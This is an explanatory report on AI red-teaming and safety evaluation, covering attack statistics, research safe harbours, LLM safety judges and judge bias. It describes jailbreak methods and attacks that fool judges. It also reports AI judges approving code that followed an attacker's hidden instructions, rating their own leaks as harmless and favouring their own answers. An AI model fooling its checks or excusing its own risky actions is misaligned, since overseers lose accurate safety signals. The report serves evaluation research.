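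### Getting an answer and judging its value

Red-teaming shows whether someone can get past a model's defences. In expert probing, specialists rate how much the model would help them with a task. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI made a similar distinction at a workshop reported by Stanford HAI, separating open-ended red-teaming from assessments by outside specialists in particular subjects.

A red-teamer might get a model to produce three pages on growing a pathogen. The text may look alarming, but a microbiologist might see that it omits the hardest step or contains an error that would ruin the work. Ganguli and colleagues had this problem when their crowdworkers asked for dangerous technical instructions, because nobody knew whether the workers could judge the answers.

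A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Anthropic found that under some attacks, a model's score on a test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics fell from 74% to as low as 32%. An expert using the jailbroken model might therefore get less help than they would from a version without safeguards.

Specialists who probe a model may underestimate how much an answer would help a beginner because they already know what it leaves out. If they test a version that never refuses, they also can't judge how easily an attacker would get the answer from the public product. A developer needs to know both how hard the information is to obtain and how much it would help.

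### What 300 failures can show

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to break a model and all of them fail. As with the auditor who found a monitor on all 300 runs in a sample, a true rate of 1% would produce this result only about 5% of the time, if the attempts are independent. After n independent failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 1% for 300 failures.

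Attack success rates can also be far below 1%. On the hardest challenge that Mulla and colleagues studied, 0.03% of attempts succeeded, or roughly 17 of 55,201. A team that made 300 independent attempts at that rate would find nothing about 91% of the time. Across all 30 challenges, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved nearly half of the challenges they tried.

The upper bound rises sharply if the attempts are not independent. Ten people might each try 30 small variations of their own idea. If all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has tested only ten ideas, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

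Even if the attempts are independent, the 1% applies only to attempts of the kind the team made. If all 300 were blunt requests in English, it doesn't apply to requests in Bengali or to attacks on an agent that reads email. A very large number of attempts doesn't solve this problem. In the 2022 exercise, nearly 39,000 attacks still didn't include a type that Anthropic's own staff found.

A determined adversary also chooses attacks deliberately. They learn from each refusal, concentrate on whatever seems weakest and may wait for someone else to discover a better method. An adversary needs only the best attempt to succeed, whereas a random sample estimates how often a typical one does.

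A successful attack can prove that a system has a weakness, but red-teamers can't rule out weaknesses by failing to find any. In Anthropic's public demonstration, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. None of the 183 people in its earlier bounty had found one, but if each had had the same chance, the group would still have failed about 58% of the time. The exercises used different filters and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the bounty result was weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

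Contests can also make attacks look easier than they would be in the real world. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week. A criminal would have to judge the answers without the grader, and Anthropic might notice repeated attempts and update its defences.

A failed search is more informative if the same people have succeeded elsewhere. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, contestants did not know which models they were attacking, and most models drew a similar number of attackers. The low success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore unlikely to reflect a weak group of testers. The time it takes to break a model is also informative, and in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, it ranged from minutes for some models to many hours for others. Red-teaming can thus show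 that one model is harder to break than another, even though it can't show that either is safe.

### Testing without an invitation

An uninvited researcher who tests whether a model will give dangerous advice may break the developer's terms of service, which often prohibit attempts to get around safeguards. The developer can then close the researcher's account, which may end other work that depends on it. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research.

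American law adds to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them for bypassing technical controls on copyrighted works. It isn't clear how either law applies to attacks on language models, but even an unlikely lawsuit can deter a student or a small non-profit. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose less sensitive questions for this reason. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from people who went ahead with the work, so it omits those who were deterred completely.

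They propose that developers make two promises, together called a safe harbour. A legal promise would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits by the company, and a technical one would protect their accounts. In return, researchers would stay within an agreed scope, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly, keeping dangerous details private for a fixed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the only judge of good faith. The promises could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues also want governments to clarify the law.

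Developers reasonably worry that an attacker could claim to be a researcher, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon and someone testing whether the model provides them may send the same message. Longpre and colleagues answer that a company could judge people by what they do afterwards, and that an attacker who never reports the flaw would get no protection. Universities or other trusted organisations could also vet researchers and give them traceable accounts.

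This answer is more convincing for lawsuits than for blocking accounts. A company can investigate for months before it sues, but it may have only minutes to decide whether to block someone who seems to be seeking help with a pathogen. Vetting researchers in advance would help, though it could exclude capable people who don't belong to an institution.

OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. A month later, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for standard flaw reports and a centre to pass them to every affected company, because researchers often reported flaws to only one developer or to nobody.

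In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. Under its general disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing, but the rules of its jailbreak bounty are much stricter.

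The law has changed less. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work.

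### Is red-teaming for show?

Some researchers argue that red-teaming can reassure the public without reducing much risk. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warns that red-teaming may be more for show than for protection, partly because there is no agreement on its scope or on how to assess it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that exercises favour risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have already caused public controversy. A company could truthfully advertise thousands of hours of red-teaming even if every attacker sought weapons information and nobody tested whether the model would help a stalker.

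Some red-teaming exercises have found real weaknesses and led to repairs. Anthropic described the kinds of attack that had worked against its filters, and one change in its redesigned system cut successful attacks by human red-teamers by more than half. Fredrikson says that developers' models have become substantially harder to break since 2024, though his company sells red-teaming and benefits if people believe it works.

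The criticism is fairest when a developer says only that experts tested its model. Feffer and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret red-teaming results without the instructions the testers followed. Readers also need to know which version of the model the testers attacked, how many people took part, how long they spent, and what the developer changed afterwards. In a confidential bounty, only the developer can publish most of this.

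## How accurate are language models as safety judges?

Gray Swan's tracker lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, which would take one person about 70 years of full-time work to grade at a minute each. Evaluators therefore leave most grading to automated judges, so published attack success rates depend heavily on the judges' accuracy.

### From an answer to a score

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes the AILuminate safety benchmarks, released a new test of how well models resist jailbreaks in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives information that helps someone carry it out. A clear refusal scores 0 on both. A neutral account of why burglars prefer some houses might score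 1 on both, and a workable plan for a burglary would score 2 for the help it gives.

The evaluator puts the rubric, the request and the answer into a prompt and asks the judge for a score or a label. A cut-off turns the score into a verdict. For most kinds of harm in the MLCommons test, an answer fails if it scores 2 on either question, so an answer that condemns burglary but still provides a plan for it fails. Other judges give a number between 0 and 1, and the evaluator chooses the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more harmful answers but flags more harmless ones.

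Some jailbreaks make grading harder by getting the model to answer in code or inside a story. The MLCommons judge first checks for a refusal, then checks whether the answer needs decoding, and then scores it.

MLCommons checked its judge against 859 human-labelled answers, which it also used to choose between candidate judges.

### Prompted models, classifiers and panels

A general-purpose model with a suitable prompt is the easiest judge to set up. An evaluator can change the judge's definition of harm by rewriting the prompt, but small changes in wording may also change the verdicts.

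A trained classifier, such as Meta's LlamaGuard-3, is a model given extra training on labelled examples specifically to judge safety. Classifiers can be small and run with little computing power, but they learn what counts as harm from training examples that may not match the test at hand.

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, for instance by majority vote. AILuminate uses a panel of language models as its judge. MLCommons keeps the panel's models and prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to score well with the panel. It also doesn't test any model that is part of the panel. Judges can favour their own answers, and they can make the same mistakes as one another. MLCommons publishes the rubric and the panel's error rates, but outsiders need permission to examine the panel.

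All three kinds are much cheaper than people. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about a tenth of that for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. If each verdict takes 2,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, grading 3,000 answers would cost $18 with GPT-4o and less than $2 with Maverick. A person who spent two minutes on each answer would need 100 hours. If Gray Swan's 8.5 million conversations were that short, grading them all would cost about $51,000 with GPT-4o or $5,000 with Maverick.

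### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Two figures describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes as harmless. The rate the judge reports includes the harmful answers it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

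*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this equation to recover the true rate, a correction that dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an attack really succeeds 10% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 15% of the 900 harmless answers, which is 135. It therefore reports 225 successes, or 22.5%, more than twice the true rate. The formula corrects this:

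(0.225 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.075 ÷ 0.75 = 10%.

The judge is right more than 85% of the time, but false alarms outnumber real successes here because harmless answers are nine times as common as harmful ones. The same judge would distort an estimate much less for a model that failed half the time.

Evaluators never know a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a set of human-labelled answers (a calibration set) and reporting a margin of error. This works if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the calibration set and in the real test. Attacks often produce unusual answers, which can change those rates.

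Suppose that on these unusual answers both figures fall to 0.60. The judge now catches 60 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly flags 360 of the 900 harmless ones, so it reports 42%. An evaluator who corrects this with the old figures gets

(0.42 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 36%.

The corrected figure is more than three times the true rate, and readers may trust it more because someone has corrected it.

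Using the right figures would bring the estimate back to 10%, but with a much larger margin of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. With 300 answers, an observed rate of 42% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The correction divides this by 0.60 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.20, which raises it to about 14 points, so the evaluator could hardly tell a 10% success rate from 30%. With the better judge, the corrected standard error would be about 3 points. Both calculations leave out the uncertainty in each judge's own figures, which would widen the margins further.

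When a judge that misses most harm reports none, no correction can tell us much about the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied customer-service-style transaction agents rather than safety, found that a judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. It concluded that a near-zero rate from such a judge is little evidence of the true rate. If a model gave 6 harmful answers out of 300 and the judge had a one-in-five chance of catching each, the judge would miss all six about 26% of the time.

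### A correction that gives less than zero

MLCommons reported that its panel passed 16.4% of harmful answers as harmless (a sensitivity of 0.836) and flagged 37.9% of harmless answers as harmful (a specificity of 0.621). It had tuned the panel to miss as little harm as possible, even though this meant more false alarms.

With those rates, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 37.9% of the time. Yet across the eight models in the benchmark, the panel reported unsafe answers to only 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of jailbreaks. The formula turns the second figure into

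(0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) ÷ (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) ≈ −42%,

which is impossible. The error rates measured on the 859 labelled answers therefore can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. The labelled answers came from only 15 requests, and they probably included more borderline cases and fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

Maple and colleagues warn that the unsafe-answer rates are not precise. They rely more on grades, which are based on how each model's rate compares with that of a reference model scored by the same judge, so some of the error cancels. But false alarms make models look more alike. If the reference model truly fails 10% of the time and another model 30%, the ratio is three and the second model should be graded "Poor". The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 would report rates of 22.5% and 37.5%, a ratio of about 1.7, which would raise the second model's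 grade to "Fair".

Judging errors may also explain why three of the eight models in the benchmark appeared safer under attack than when they received the same requests plainly. The judge may have failed to decode some harmful answers, though the models may also have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them. MLCommons had to drop one category of attack from the results because the judge couldn't handle it.

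The judge in an earlier version of the benchmark, from 2025, passed 17.1% of harmful answers and flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. MLCommons said at the time that these error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions and that version 1.0 would lower them. The false-alarm rate went up instead, though the two versions used different attacks and models, so the later judge may have had harder answers to grade. Better accuracy is becoming more urgent because MLCommons plans to turn AILuminate results into a risk label that companies can use when they buy AI systems.

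### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Montreal institute Mila, is a large check of judges against people. The researchers argue that earlier checks used answers too unlike the ones that attacks produce. They identify three changes, which they call shifts, that can make a judge less accurate:

- Attack shift: attacks can produce garbled or otherwise strange text that differs from the harmful answers a judge has learned to recognise.
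- Model shift: a judge tested on one model's answers may misread the style of another.
- Data shift: some harms are harder to recognise than others. Subtle propaganda, for instance, may be harder to spot than explicit violence.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used public benchmark, and tried them on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five attacks. One repeated the plain request. Another, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 slightly scrambled versions of it. A third had another language model keep rewriting the request. The last two searched for strings of characters that would make the model comply, and one of them used a judge's verdicts to guide the search.

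An existing judge, StrongREJECT, first sorted the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. (The paper once gives the total as 6,442, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 labels add up to 6,642.) The researchers labelled the first batch themselves and hired labellers for the second. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' verdicts and agreed with 95% of them.

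Of the answers StrongREJECT flagged, people rated only 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful, even though they used a generous definition. They scored the model's compliance from 1 to 5 and counted 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful, so malicious code that would never run still counted.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the judges scored 51%, 54% and 59% overall. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier varied with the model that wrote the answers. On plain requests, it judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

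A different cut-off would not have helped much. The researchers calculated how often each judge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one, a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. A perfect judge would do this every time, and random guessing would do it half the time. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, JailJudge did it between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Averaging the judges' scores did not fix the problem either. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

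These results apply to difficult answers, all of which StrongREJECT had already flagged. The set therefore left out the plain refusals that make up most of the output of a failed attack. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), all the prompted judges scored above 0.9 out of 1 at telling refusals from harmful answers, so a judge's accuracy over everything an attack produces would be much higher than 50%. But difficult answers matter most for an attack success rate, because a judge is likely to count them as successes by mistake. A more serious limitation is that all four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers did not test the strongest general models.

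### Attacks that fool the judge

Best-of-N shows how a judge's errors can inflate a published attack success rate. Researchers usually count a request as broken if the judge flags any answer to it, so an attack can seem to get stronger just because the attacker makes more tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. After 1,000 tries on a model that never does anything harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 10,000 tries, it is nearly certain.

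*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flagged answers that people also rated harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The paper also found that answers did not become consistently more harmful as the attacks went through more rounds of improvement. Some published attacks may therefore have become better at exploiting judges' errors rather than at getting harmful answers, and some defences may be stronger than they look.

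The simplest proposed remedy is to collect several flagged answers to each request before concluding that the model complied with it. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, the chance that the model really complied at least once is 22% with one flagged answer, 71% with five and 92% with ten. In practice, a judge may make the same mistake on all ten, so it would be safer to have a person read a few of them.

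The researchers also recommend multiplying success rates by the judge's precision. This is easier than the full formula because people only have to label flagged answers, but it leaves out harmful answers the judge missed. In the earlier example, 90 of the 225 flagged answers were harmful, so precision was 40%. Multiplying 22.5% by 0.40 gives 9%, slightly below the true 10%. If a judge missed half of all harmful answers, the corrected figure would be half the true rate.

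Finally, they released two sets of test material. ReliableBench keeps the 41 of the 100 requests that judges graded most accurately. This raises average accuracy from 57% to 70%, which is still low for a set chosen because it is easy to grade. ReliableBench makes comparisons between attacks more dependable, but an evaluator who used it alone would stop testing for harms that are hard to recognise. JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one of the judges graded correctly, for people who want to build better judges.

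### Agreeing 78% of the time and finding nothing

Judges can also make a dangerous model look safe. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label the same 900 answers from a Gemma model as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that researchers can run on their own computers, agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the answers but labelled none of them as compliance, while the reference judge labelled 128 that way.

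This did not show in the overall figure because most of the answers were refusals. A program that labelled every answer a refusal would have agreed with the reference judge 71.6% of the time.

Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96 of the 128 answers as evasions and the other 32 as refusals. This is partly because the rubric listed retreating into fiction or an educational overview as signs of evasion, and some of the attacks asked for harmful instructions in the form of a story or a history lesson. Small judges seem to have judged these answers by their form and missed the harmful instructions in them. Larger models and those that reasoned before answering did much better. For example, gpt-oss-20b labelled 119 of the 128 correctly.

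Bin Safi recommends that evaluators publish how many times a judge used each label. This costs nothing and requires no human labels, and readers who saw a zero beside "compliance" would know to look more closely. The counts wouldn't reveal a judge that uses every label but assigns them to the wrong answers.

### Layout, length and wording

A good judge should give the same verdict if someone adds blank lines to an answer or rewords it without changing its meaning. Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, built the Judge Reliability Harness, free software that tests this. It changes the layout, wording or length of answers from a benchmark. It also rewrites some answers so that the correct verdict reverses, and submits others several times unchanged. It then counts how often the judge gives the expected verdict.

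The judges tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Their average scores across the tests ranged from 61% to 74% on HarmBench and from 63% to 79% on FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety. Maverick did best on both, at a fraction of the cost of the others. The judges did considerably worse at grading school essays from 1 to 6, a task with more possible wrong answers.

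Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than changes in wording. On HarmBench, judges gave the expected verdict for 72% of paraphrased answers but only 50% to 62% of those with a new layout. On FORTRESS, however, they did better with new layouts (73% to 83%) than with paraphrases (58%). Most tests used only about ten answers, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 15 points. The study is stronger evidence that judges can be unstable than it is for any ranking of the changes or the judges.

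In another experiment, Dev and colleagues used records of AI agents at work, which are much longer than single answers. They edited 16 records to add a violation and 16 to remove one. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 clean records. A panel of the best three judges did no better than GPT-4o or Maverick alone.

An answer's opening words can also mislead a judge. *HarmMetric Eval* found that prompted judges overrate the harmfulness of answers that promise a step-by-step guide but then provide nothing. An apology can make an answer seem safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an earlier study in which apologetic openings shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A developer might therefore get a better safety score by training its model to apologize, without making the model any safer.

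Judges' explanations do not reliably reveal such influences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) asked six older models to choose the better of two answers to everyday factual questions, with made-up dates attached to the answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. The models were judging quality rather than safety, but the result is a reason not to accept a safety verdict just because its explanation sounds sensible.

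### Where judges do well

Some judges agree closely with people. *JailMeter* (2026) presents a judge that extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the harmful request, then decides from that evidence alone. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer follows the malicious intent and is complete. It matched the human labels on 97.27% of 330 answers, none of which were refusals.

The test set had no easy refusals, so they can't explain this score. Extracting the evidence probably helps, because it removes the apologies, stories and empty promises that mislead other judges. The definition of success probably matters too. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial and incorrect help as harmful, which leaves more room for disagreement than asking whether an answer is complete. But the JailMeter team built both the judge and the test, so the two may suit each other unusually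 well. No one has yet tried JailMeter on the answers that the other judges got wrong, so we don't know how much of the gap between 97% and 50% comes from the judge.

The panel of three judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 answers. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology. If the true jailbreak success rate were 10%, the panel would report 9.7%, because its false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out. If the true rate were 40%, it would report only 32%, making the most vulnerable models look safer than they are. The researchers rechecked human labels only where they disagreed with the panel, which could raise the agreement figure but not lower it, although the labellers did not see the earlier verdicts.

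Similar totals are weaker evidence of a judge's accuracy than agreement on individual answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people rated 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe. GPT-4o may have disagreed with people about only 14 answers, or about far more if it missed some unsafe answers and flagged safe ones in their place.

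A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge that does well on weapons and violence may therefore be a poor choice for checking answers about debt or medicine.

### How far do people agree about harm?

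All these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being correct, but people disagree about harm too. Nine people independently rated 40 of MLCommons' answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 on whether an answer broke the rules, but only 0.63 on how much it would help someone do harm and 0.54 on whether it treated the harm as acceptable. They often reached the same verdict for different reasons. Each of the remaining 819 answers was then labelled by only one person, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

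Bin Safi had pairs of people label two small samples, and they agreed on 85.0% of one and 78.9% of the other. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.80 and 0.70, far above the 0.32 among reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise. People also found more compliance in the same answers than the reference judge did, 27.1% against 16.5% in one sample.

Disagreement of this size limits how accurate any judge can appear. Suppose each person gives the correct yes-or-no verdict with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

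agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Suppose two equally accurate people label responses as safe or unsafe, and their errors are independent. If they agree 85% of the time, each is right about 92% of the time. A judge that was always right would then match one person's labels only about 92% of the time. A judge that matched them more often might have learned that person's habits, including their mistakes.

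Human labeling errors lower a judge's measured sensitivity much more when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and one person labels them all with 92% accuracy. That person labels 92 of the harmful answers and 72 of the 900 harmless ones as harmful. A perfect judge would flag only 92 of those 164 answers, so its sensitivity would be measured as 56%. An evaluator who used that figure in the correction formula would make a correct result wrong.

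More labels for each answer would help. If three people labelled every answer and the majority decided, about 98% of the labels would be correct, and the perfect judge's sensitivity would appear to be about 86%. This would triple the cost of labelling, and it would help less if the labellers shared the same blind spots or the rubric was unclear. Maple and colleagues plan a larger calibration set for the next version of their benchmark, with a process for settling disagreements between labellers.

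## Can one model judge another impartially?

A judge that makes mistakes at random blurs the difference between two models, but a judge whose mistakes favour one of them can make the more dangerous model look safer. A language model has no salary, shares or career, so it can't have a conflict of interest in the way an auditor can. Its verdicts can still lean to one side, for three reasons:

- The judge may have a tendency of its own, such as favouring its own answers (self-preference).
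- The people who choose the judge may have an interest in the result. A developer that tries several judges and reports the most lenient one gains in the same way as a developer that publishes the lowest of five test results.
- The developer may have trained the tested model on the judge's answers or verdicts, so that it produces what that judge rewards.

Replacing a judge that favours its own answers doesn't help much if the developer also picks the replacement.

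### Measuring self-preference

Researchers had already noticed that models rated their own text highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether this happens because the models recognise the text as their own. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles and compared their own summaries with those of another model or a person. The order of the summaries strongly affected the verdicts, so the researchers asked for each verdict twice, with the order swapped. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%.

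GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own with 73.5% accuracy. After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. Models favoured their own summaries more strongly as they became better at recognising them.

The difficulty is that a strong model may choose its own summary because it really is better. Later researchers therefore looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse. But a question that a model got wrong is usually also hard for it to judge, so it may choose its own wrong answer by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by swapping in another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then calculated

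excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer),

with the same better answer as the alternative each time. On a general knowledge test, for example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%. It picked other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 43%, which leaves an excess of 19 percentage points.

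Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In a rerun of the news summary experiment, GPT-4 chose its own weaker summaries a little under half the time, but it chose other models' weaker summaries more often. The rerun was small, with 59 cases from one set of articles and 104 from the other. Elsewhere, some self-preference remained after the control, mainly in larger models.

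### Twenty judges and equally good answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared only answers of nearly equal quality. Twenty models each answered 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

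Each of the twenty models then judged pairs that included its own answer. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the model made it both times. Some judges stick to their choices more than others, so the researchers subtracted a baseline from pairs that other models had written:

self-preference = share of firm choices for its own answer − share of firm choices for a given answer by another model.

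LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias figure, at 74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points, so it tended to choose other models' answers over its own. Eight models clearly favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear bias. Stronger models were not reliably fairer. Seven of the twenty did poorly at telling a clearly better answer from a worse one, so their bias figures mean little.

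The baseline can't completely remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes them. If a judge favors lists and also writes more lists than other models, it will choose its own answers unusually often, and the method will count this as self-preference. "Equal quality" also depends on the preferences of GPT-5 and Gemini. When experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, they agreed with the automatic pairing 79.8% of the time. The answers were deliberately chosen as close cases, but some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal.

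To reduce the bias, the researchers had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, to about 9 points, so the other three improved much less. Asking the judge to reason before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse, and Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning gave inconsistent results.

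### Does self-preference affect safety verdicts?

These experiments measured general quality, and there is less evidence on safety. The clearest result comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), in which Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models to rate risky actions, such as sending confidential documents to outsiders. They showed the same action either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done.

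Models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own. Just telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. Evaluators can therefore avoid most of the problem by giving the judge the transcript in a new conversation, as they usually do. The bias is more worrying in AI agents that check their own actions as they work.

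Two studies of ordinary safety judging found little favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used a panel of three models as judges and found no strong sign that judges were easier on models from their own family. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro when it judged alone. It was also the least stable judge and agreed least with people.

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged whether AI counsellors' replies were harmful, and a Gemini model then judged the same replies. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of those from Gemini 2.5. The researchers took this as evidence that judges don't favour models from their own family. But for five of the eight counsellors, the judges agreed only about half the time, as would be expected by chance, so the comparison could easily have missed a bias. Agreement rates also don't show which judge was more lenient,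 or towards which counsellors.

Ulurmak and Kurban see a conflict of interest when a model judges a safety-filtered version of itself or of a closely related model. None of these studies tested that case directly.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

A judge model can overrate another model without any tendency to favour it. If both learned the same falsehood from similar training data, the judge will accept the other model's error as correct.

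Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.22 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69. They are then both wrong on 15% of the questions, when independent models would both be wrong on only 4%. If one of them judged the other from its own knowledge, it would miss three-quarters of the other's errors instead of a fifth. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer.)

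Nine language models, working without an answer key, judged answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

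Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued, choosing a judge from another company protects less against bias than it used to. But the models in the study are now old, and the results are correlations, which can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

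The questions came from exams, so the study doesn't show how often judges miss the same harms. Shared errors probably matter most when a safety verdict depends on knowledge. Two similar models might both recognise a request for a bomb recipe but accept the same wrong drug dose.

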